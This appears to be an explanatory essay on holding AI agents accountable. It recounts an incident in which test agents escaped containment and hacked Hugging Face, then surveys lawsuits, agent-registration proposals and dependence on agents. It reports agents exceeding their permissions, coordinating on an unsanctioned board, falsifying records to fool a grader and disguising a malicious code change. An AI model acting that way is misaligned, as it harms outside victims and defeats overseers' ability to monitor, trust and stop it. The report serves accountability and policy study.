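In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to a research model it had never intended to release, with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It was the developer, operator and principal at once.

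| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to an internal system that agents have taken over, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
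| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation, which does not yet point to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

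OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in, or seven from its end, to discover that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it knew so little that it asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI might be a victim too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and points out that an attack on a bank or hospital could have been more serious.

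Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself but could not identify the operator. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial or an open-weight model. It reported the incident to law enforcement. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. According to *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the company eventually recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions.

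The two companies connected the intrusion to the agents by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. By the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had already done its own investigation, found the name of an OpenAI server, and replaced two of the same credentials. An agent ID would have made this faster only if the agents had presented one, which intruders have no reason to do.

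Stopping the agents also took longer than identifying them. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 20 July and reported that everything running on the research model's family had stopped by 23 July. It then discovered another, little-used version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the models and the computers and had strong reasons to act quickly, but it did not have a complete list of what was running.

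### What the records could show

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

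The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and written reasoning. In at least 96 of them, or about 7 per cent, agents had falsified some entries about what they had done. All the falsified entries that METR found were small and obvious tests. The falsification was aimed at the program that would mark the agents' work, rather than at human investigators. METR could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

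Many transcripts also had small parts missing. METR estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. These faults hardly matter for a claim against OpenAI, because the company admits that its agents carried out the attack and Hugging Face has separate records of it. They would matter far more if the agents had belonged to several companies and a court had to decide which agent did what.

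The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that took the researchers some time to notice. In one case, an agent in the attack had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

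OpenAI limited METR's investigation to certain dates and questions, and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how it had handled the incident, which a court would most need to understand. By Bovens's test, METR supplied information but did not act as a forum, because it could not order OpenAI to answer or impose consequences.

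### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, and misled people about how safely it tested them. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that, in the preceding weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give investigators full details. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

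The complaint's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes the air over a town. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

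Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay civil penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation.

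The penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe 200,000 dollars, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million customers, the total would be 2.5 billion dollars. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, because it could prevent another attack.

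OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It cited the technical and independent reports it had published and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep cooperating with the attorney general's office. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports part of this reply, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

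A company can be liable for a problem that its whole industry shares. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a US appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case concerned reasonable care, so it does not directly resolve California's claims, but a judge could reason similarly about what counts as an unfair practice.

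The early warnings may be harder for OpenAI to explain. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The report also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages in early July. But the law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, so the alert that on-call staff investigated in June may count against OpenAI even if nobody told its leaders.

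Because an AI agent is not an employee, the law does not treat what it records as the company's knowledge in the way it treats what an employee knows. METR found agents acknowledging in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. That reasoning was in OpenAI's systems during the nine days when the company did not know what its agents had done. A court might still ask whether a careful company would have checked it.

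The nuisance claim is less certain, because courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning that the doctrine should not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI concerns the company's own dangerous activity rather than something it sold, which makes it more like the polluting factory.

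Other laws would be hard to apply. The hacking law in Amazon's case against Perplexity applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Product liability also fits poorly, because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. For the same reason, Europe's new product liability directive would not apply to that model even if the victims had been private individuals in France.

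Applying the rules on employers' liability might not have settled the matter either. According to METR, the agents had instructions to solve each task only by the intended method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program. If human employees had hacked another company to cheat on their employer's test, a court might decide that they had acted for themselves. Hugging Face's clearest route to damages is probably a negligence claim, in which it could cite the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could respond, as AB 316 allows, that others were partly at fault, such as the people who had left Hugging Face credentials in public view.

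California easily found a defendant that could pay. Other states are also investigating, and Axios reports that Alabama has demanded documents from OpenAI and several others have asked it to preserve its records. If an anonymous hobbyist had run the same agents on rented computers, the same laws could have made the hobbyist liable. But Hugging Face would have had to find the hobbyist without the help of a security team searching its own files, and the hobbyist would probably have had little money to pay for the damage.

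## Proposals to register agents or make them companies

The mill can sue the bakery but not the bakery's agent, which owns nothing and is not a legal person. Several scholars and the governments of Argentina and Delaware have proposed changing that. Some would register agents so that people can find out who is behind them. Others would put an agent in charge of a company with its own money, so that victims can collect compensation from it.

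### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues, who distinguished thin from thick identity, propose a company that humans own and AIs run, called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Suppose the bakery owner sets one up to buy supplies and puts in 5,000 euros. A public register gives the company a unique number and shows who owns it. A sale of the company takes effect only once the register shows the new owner.

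The owner gives a secret cryptographic key to an AI manager, which can then spend the company's money, make contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers to sub-agents. Every order carries a digital certificate made with the key or one of the tokens. The mill checks the certificate against the register, which can also show what each agent may do. Arbel and colleagues expect the check to take less than a second.

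An order counts as the company's act, and binds it, if and only if it carries a valid certificate. A certified order from a faulty sub-agent would still bind the company, because the law would not recognise sub-agents separately. The mill would not have to argue about apparent authority, but the rule could be harsh on an owner whose key a thief has copied.

If the agent cheats the mill out of 600 euros, the mill can sue the A-corp and a court can seize the money. The owner usually can't lose more than the 5,000 euros. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit because it encourages people to use A-corps, and because penalising owners for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. Courts could still take the owner's other property if the owner ordered the fraud, mixed the company's money with the bakery's or left the company with too little money.

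The proposal is inconsistent about privacy. It puts owners on a public register, but also states that a business would not ordinarily learn who is behind an agent. If the certificate shows the company's number, anyone could look up the owner in the register.

### Whether penalties would change what the agent does

Arbel and colleagues also expect an A-corp to behave like a single agent that avoids penalties. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power its AIs need, so a court could take both away.

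This depends on who pays for the computing power and on the agent's goal. If the bakery pays for the agent through a monthly subscription, seizing the company's 5,000 euros would not stop the agent from running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, so the threat of losing money would have deterred them only if the loss could also have lowered their scores.

The company's profits also belong to its human owner, who can withdraw them or close the company. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner has little reason to let an AI spend the money on its own goals, though they suggest that a successful AI might earn a kind of salary. A manager whose goal is to make the bakery profitable has reason to protect the company's money, but one with some other goal may have much less to lose.

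In one example of how AIs inside the company might work together, an AI manager told to book a flight to Istanbul considers working with a copy of itself that has been told to book one to Copenhagen. If the manager shares its key, the copy may spend the money on the wrong flight. The manager might therefore let the copy compare airport taxis at first, and give it more authority as trust grows. The argument is that managers that share their keys carelessly would bankrupt their companies, and the companies that survived would be those whose AIs worked towards the same goals.

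The incentive to be careful is plausible, since human companies treat new employees in much the same way. But the manager has to predict what another AI will do, and Arbel and colleagues accept that AIs may not know even their own goals. Eliminating badly run companies doesn't require that knowledge, but it relies on failures, some of which harm outsiders. It also rewards profit rather than honesty, so a purchasing company that invents complaints about damp flour and is never caught will outlast an honest competitor.

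Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that language models change their choices when the legal payoffs change. The simulation supports the claim that a model can respond to a penalty it has information about, but it is much weaker evidence that a shifting group of agents would organise itself into a coherent company. Nobody has yet tried this with an A-corp.

### Registration as a bargain

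Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would register their agents voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer may prefer a partner that nobody can identify. They would eventually require registration for any agent that acts in public, and might make businesses that fail to check an agent's credentials share liability for any harm it causes.

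Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, relies on rewards instead and proposes three levels of registration:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and offers legal protections, including limited liability, as a reward for registering.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a contract that both people and software can read, for resolving disputes.

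Courts could remove the limit on liability in cases of abuse. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, so that the scheme could sustain itself without government mandates.

The bond would fix a weakness of the A-corp, whose owner might withdraw most of the cash before anyone makes a claim. The mill also wouldn't have to judge an AI's goals, because it could check how much money was available. But limited liability mainly attracts people who expect victims to find them, such as a bakery owner who wants to protect a house. A fraudster who expects to stay anonymous has no good reason to register.

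Blycha and colleagues propose registering agents as legal objects tied to identified people or companies, without treating the agents as persons. This keeps a person or company responsible for each agent, but only while that person is alive or the company exists.

### Suing an agent as if it were a ship

Leibo and colleagues suggest placing duties on the AI itself when an agent has outlived its owner. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A society could let courts enforce an AI's contracts and penalise the AI without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

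Leibo and colleagues model their proposal on maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law allows claimants to sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody pays the claim, sell it. Under the proposal, a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Arresting a ship is effective partly because it is a single valuable object that has to enter ports. An agent may have copies elsewhere, and its software may have no resale value if it runs on a model that anyone can download for free. Arrest also works because shipowners usually want their ships back and will offer a guarantee to get them released, but an ownerless agent has nobody to offer one.

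Arrest can fail even with a real ship. In 2013 the *Rhosus*, a cargo ship flying Moldova's flag, stopped in Beirut with 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. Inspectors would not let it leave, creditors obtained orders for its arrest, and its operator abandoned it. The authorities moved the cargo to a port warehouse, and the ship sank in the harbour in 2018. The cargo exploded in August 2020 and killed more than 200 people. Journalists who searched for the ship's owner found a series of companies in Panama and the Marshall Islands.

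Suing an ownerless agent would still be worthwhile if a court could reach its money, for example by ordering an issuer to freeze the agent's stablecoins.

### Argentina's Automated Companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies", a kind of non-human corporation that AI agents would run entirely. Article 14 would require such a company to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the three proposers of the A-corp. The company's assets would be available to pay for harm its agents caused. The bill was before Congress when the post appeared in June.

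The post says the required name works as a label but not as a restraint. The bill has no register of digital keys and does not require companies to disclose their real owners, so victims might not be able to tell which company's agent had harmed them. The criticism is sound, although the three scholars are comparing the bill with their own proposal.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

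Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, and a single owner, called the member, would fund it. The state would first test AICs in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a committee can exempt companies from some laws. Each test could last up to 24 months.

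An AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, and the draft would fill this gap. Courts would presume that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that it knew whatever it could work out from its training. An AIC that sent false complaints about damp flour could not easily argue that nobody had intended to deceive the mill.

The member's own money would be safe from most claims if the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred. Among other tests, the AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that minimum in cash. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set. If it were 50,000 dollars and the AIC owed 60,000, the AIC would need more than 110,000 dollars in assets, including at least 50,000 in cash.

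| What happens | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|
| The AIC causes harm while it has enough capital | Normally only the AIC |
| The AIC causes harm while it has too little capital | The AIC, and possibly the member |
| The member uses the AIC for fraud or knowingly breaks the law through it | Both |
| The member should have known that the AIC was working outside its stated purpose | Both |

The member would also remain liable for harm caused by their own conduct. Another clause requires the member to add money whenever necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. If the AIC lost a million-dollar lawsuit, its debts would exceed its assets, and a creditor could argue that the member had to make up the difference. Read literally, the clause would defeat much of the purpose of limited liability, so lawmakers would need to clarify it.

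During the trial, AICs could deal only with other organisations, not with individual consumers. An AIC would have to tell each organisation who its member was and that the member's liability was limited. The mill could then ask for a guarantee before supplying flour on credit. A second mill whose website the agent crashed would get no warning, because it never agreed to deal with the AIC.

The draft handles ownerless agents better than present law. An AIC dissolves automatically if it has no member, and every applicant must swear that it can shut its agent down. The legislature also reserves the power to amend or repeal the law for every existing AIC, much as states did for corporations after the *Dartmouth College* case. However, dissolving the company would not stop its software, so the state would still depend on someone to shut the agent down.

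Delaware's proposal was still a draft on 19 November, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Lawmakers expected to consider it in January 2027, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. It would need a three-fifths majority in each house. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that on 26 October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

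### Who gains from the shield

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has called the AIC a "solution in search of a problem" and worries that owners would use it to outsource liability. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, replied that the state was "not trying to shield liability" but trying to define who bears it. That is hard to reconcile with what the bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware, which was that the liability shield was the incentive for companies to join the trial.

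Whether the shield hurts victims depends on what they could have claimed without it. If the bakery owner trades personally and an agent orders flour within its authority, the owner probably owes the mill the full price. If an AIC places the order, the mill may be able to collect only from the AIC. The victim of a fraud that nobody ordered could be better off with an AIC, because today they might not be able to prove that anyone was careless. The minimum capital determines how much of that victim's loss the company can cover.

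Pope Leo XIV warned in October 2026 that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. The experiments on delegation partly support this concern, because people escaped punishment more easily when someone or something else made the harmful choice. People could also shift blame to an AI-run company. The risk would be smaller if the law required a named person to explain the company's conduct in public, a separate duty from paying its debts.

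The historian Yuval Noah Harari has criticised Argentina's plan, arguing that an AI has nothing to lose in bankruptcy. A human director whose company fails may lose a career, but the same model can start managing another company the next day. One reply, based on the A-corp proposal, is that the AI would lose the resources it needs for its goal. As with other penalties, that would deter the AI only if its goal depended on that particular company. Penalties can deter the human owner more reliably, provided the owner has invested enough to care about losing it.

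Harari also warns that corporate personhood would give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post answers that agents are entering these systems anyway, so the choice is whether they act anonymously or under registered names. But a state can hold a company accountable for harm without granting it every power that human-run companies have. Delaware's draft lets only the human side start lawsuits in an AIC's name and bars AICs from banking, though not from political campaigning.

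Critics can also argue that existing law is enough. Desai and Riedl would leave responsibility with people and the companies that deploy agents. An AI agent called Luna already sets prices and hires staff at a shop in San Francisco, without a new kind of company. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of a legal AI company cite a related, earlier argument that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from operating a company.

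If that is right, an owner who only wants limited liability could form an ordinary company and let an agent run it, without meeting the AIC's minimum capital requirement. The AIC would mostly attract businesses that wanted exemptions from other rules or more certainty about their liability. Its stricter requirements would protect the public only if Delaware also required AI-run businesses to use the new form.

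### When registries compete

Registries earn fees and influence by attracting business, which gives them a reason to ask fewer questions. State Senator Stephanie Hansen told Delaware News that testing AI in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states". Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who wants to ban companies run by algorithms, fears that such companies would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least.

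Registration can identify a company without identifying the person behind it, which is already a problem with ordinary companies. For *Global Shell Games*, published in 2014, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

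Delaware's draft could repeat the problem. During the trial, the member of an AIC must be an organisation formed in Delaware, such as a limited liability company, whose owners need not appear on the public record. Applicants would give the state more information, but the public could not see it. A victim would learn the member's name but might have to sue to find out who owns it. The A-corp avoids this by requiring identifiable human owners, but public registers of owners can face legal obstacles. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to everyone, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy.

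Shipping has had competing registries for much longer. A Greek owner can register a ship in Panama or Liberia to save on taxes and wages. Critics call this sailing under a flag of convenience. International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term.

Other countries responded by checking the ships themselves. In 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker flying Liberia's flag, spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany. European countries then agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. Ships from badly rated registries face more inspections, which gives registries a reason to compete on safety as well as price. Liberia's registry later became one of the better-rated ones.

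Countries also made it possible for victims to be paid without first finding the ship's owner. Under a 1992 treaty, tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance against spills, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Countries that have joined the treaty must enforce the insurance requirement for tankers using their ports, wherever the ships are registered.

Banks, marketplaces and computing providers could refuse to deal with any AI agent that lacked insurance or a bond that a victim could claim on, whichever registry it came from. Arbel and colleagues likewise suggest using access to American markets and computing power to keep companies from escaping to lax jurisdictions. Such requirements would make a weak registry less useful, but they would not identify an agent's owner.

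Ports cannot control ships that can trade elsewhere. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil under false flags or the flags of countries with lax oversight, often with doubtful insurance and hidden owners. They keep operating because some buyers want the oil. An unregistered agent could likewise keep operating as long as enough customers and computing providers were willing to deal with it.

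## How dependence makes permissions hard to withdraw

An owner who has a full list of an agent's access tokens, and has kept them short-lived, can cut the agent off within minutes but may still decide not to. A bakery that has relied on an agent to order flour for a few years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to do it. Switching the agent off could then be worse for the bakery than putting up with its mistakes.

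### When stopping is worth the cost

Let H be the harm the owner expects from keeping the agent for another year, and C the cost of doing without it for that year. An owner who looks only at the money revokes the permission if

H > C.

H is the probability of a serious mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. C covers the work somebody else would have to do, the disruption of changing over and any business lost as a result. C grows as the bakery relies more on the agent.

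Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the agent defrauds a supplier and costs the bakery 20,000 euros in legal fees and lost contracts. The expected harm, H, is then 2,000 euros a year. If the owner stopped using the agent in its first week, ordering by hand would take an hour a week, worth 20 euros, or about 1,000 euros a year. That is less than H, so the owner should stop.

By the third year the bakery has three shops, and the agent deals with thirty suppliers. The employee who used to help with orders has left, and competing bakeries have cut their prices since buying agents of their own.

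| Cost of a year without the agent | First week | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering by hand | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Finding and training a buyer | €0 | €3,000 |
| Late or missing deliveries during the change | €0 | €2,000 |
| Customers lost to cheaper competitors | €0 | €4,000 |
| Total (C) | €1,000 | €14,000 |
| Expected harm of continuing (H) | €2,000 | €2,000 |

The agent is as risky as before, but the owner now keeps it. In the first week, any chance of the 20,000-euro loss above 5 per cent would have justified stopping it. In the third year, the chance would have to exceed 70 per cent.

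Part of this cost is the 5,000 euros of work that the agent saves, and the owner is right to count it because it reflects the tool's usefulness. But the owner could have reduced the costs of training and disruption. If an employee placed the orders by hand for one week every quarter, the wages would be about 400 euros a year, and the bakery might avoid most of the 5,000 euros in those two rows. That would lower the threshold from 70 per cent to about 45. Many owners would skip the exercise, since it brings in nothing in an ordinary year.

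The owner can also withdraw part of a permission, for example by checking every refund claim. Suppose the checks take 200 euros' worth of the owner's time a year and halve the expected harm. Because they reduce the expected harm by 1,000 euros, they are worth doing even in the third year.

H includes only the harm that falls on the owner. If suppliers would bear 18,000 of the 20,000 euros and could not recover it from the owner, H would drop to 200 euros, and the owner would keep the agent even in the first week. Liability rules therefore affect whether the owner revokes the agent's permissions, as well as whether suppliers are compensated, because they make the owner count other people's losses.

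### Losing skills and losing staff

C may rise partly because people forget how to do the work. The best-known evidence comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software in these studies is much simpler than an agent because it only marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor makes the decisions.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,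 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

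The fall is harder to interpret because doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations even with the software on, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had it. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The adjustments for age and sex make the second explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing revocation, because it compared doctors' performance before they had AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three phases. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Less experienced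 doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the initial one.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian result is therefore more relevant to deciding whether to withdraw a tool, but it is limited because some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so the study cannot show what happens to people who train with AI from the start. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes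 that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting losses of skill are.

An organisation can become unable to work without AI even if every remaining employee keeps their skills. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the workload of reading scans by 44 per cent. If a hospital reduced its staff to match, it would need almost 80 per cent more reading time to return to the old method, and it would probably find fewer cancers. Radiologists take years to train, so the hospital could not quickly replace the staff it had cut.

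Human skills can start to disappear before the AI is good enough to do the job, if firms and individuals stop paying for training in work that they expect machines to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A bakery owner who expects to have a better agent next year has little reason to teach an apprentice how to negotiate with mills. If that agent arrives late, the bakery will need it more than if the apprentice had been trained.

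People who try a tool briefly can still give it up. Zhou's hospital unit at Stanford tested colonoscopy software for three months, saw no significant difference in detection and stopped using it. Its doctors had worked without AI until recently, so they lost little by stopping.

### Competitors and shared suppliers

The 4,000-euro loss from customers leaving in the bakery's third year depends on whether other bakeries use agents. If none did, the owner could go back to ordering by hand without losing customers to cheaper bread. Once they all use agents, each owner may wish nobody had started but be unable to stop alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to weaken supervision too, because a company whose staff check every decision will be slower than one whose staff do not. A rule that applied to all bakeries would remove the disadvantage, which is one reason to have regulators withdraw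 some permissions instead of leaving it to each user.

Switching to another agent may give less protection than it seems to. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents in their Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own. A bakery could replace its purchasing agent with another company's product and still be subject to the same model's faults and price. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose between model providers, which helps if the user has already tested the alternative, but HubSpot's Breeze supported only OpenAI's models.

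An outage in 2024 gives some idea of the damage shared dependence can cause. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out an update to its security software, which runs deep inside Windows. The update made the software look for a 21st item of data where there were only 20, which crashed the computers running it. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. They were concentrated in large organisations, so hospitals postponed operations and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at 5.4 billion dollars.

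CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed often could not download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike still reported keeping about 97 per cent of its subscription business in the quarter that ended in October 2024. Some customers may have stayed because the product was good or CrowdStrike offered generous terms, but replacing security software on thousands of computers is also expensive and risky.

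An outage at an AI company would probably be easier to recover from, because most agents contact their model over the internet and could resume when the model came back. A subtler fault could do more damage. If an update made a model slightly more willing to approve false invoices, nothing would crash, and agents at thousands of firms might make the same mistake for weeks. Staufer and colleagues point out that concentration also has an advantage, because safety researchers need to examine only a few models. A correction to one model would also reach many agents at once.

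### Horizon and Robodebt

The condition for stopping assumes that the principal knows roughly how much harm the system does. In two scandals, officials kept a harmful system because they believed its output over the people who complained about it. One system kept accounts and the other applied a fixed formula, while people decided how to use the results, so neither was an autonomous agent.

Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Errors in the software made money appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to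 the contrary, and the subpostmasters could not get the records that might have shown a fault. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, so the helpline became an effective accountability sink, a place where complaints stop before they reach anyone who has to answer for the problem.

The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009. Ten years later, after 555 subpostmasters had sued, a High Court judge ruled that early versions of Horizon had been unreliable. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021. In 2024, a few months after a television drama had made the case famous, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more. It had taken 20 years to get a judgment and 25 to clear most of the victims.

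Taxpayers have paid most of the compensation, which passed £1 billion in 2025. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost an honour she had received from the Queen. A police investigation opened in 2020 had led to no charges by the middle of 2025. The Post Office was still using Horizon then and had extended Fujitsu's contract because the replacement was late and over budget. Keeping Horizon was less reckless than it sounds, because the later versions were much more reliable, but the extension shows how hard it is to remove a system that thousands of branches use every day.

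Australia used a scheme known as Robodebt to find welfare overpayments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, then lost their job and claimed benefits from January to June. The formula would assign them 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, making an honest claim look false. The government then expected the person to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

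Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages might be unlawful. The government still started the full scheme in 2016, and newspapers were reporting false debts within months. Ministers had already counted the expected savings in the budget, so stopping would have cost the government money, while the harm fell on people with little influence. The government stopped using the method in November 2019, shortly before conceding in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It had claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars from more than 400,000 people.

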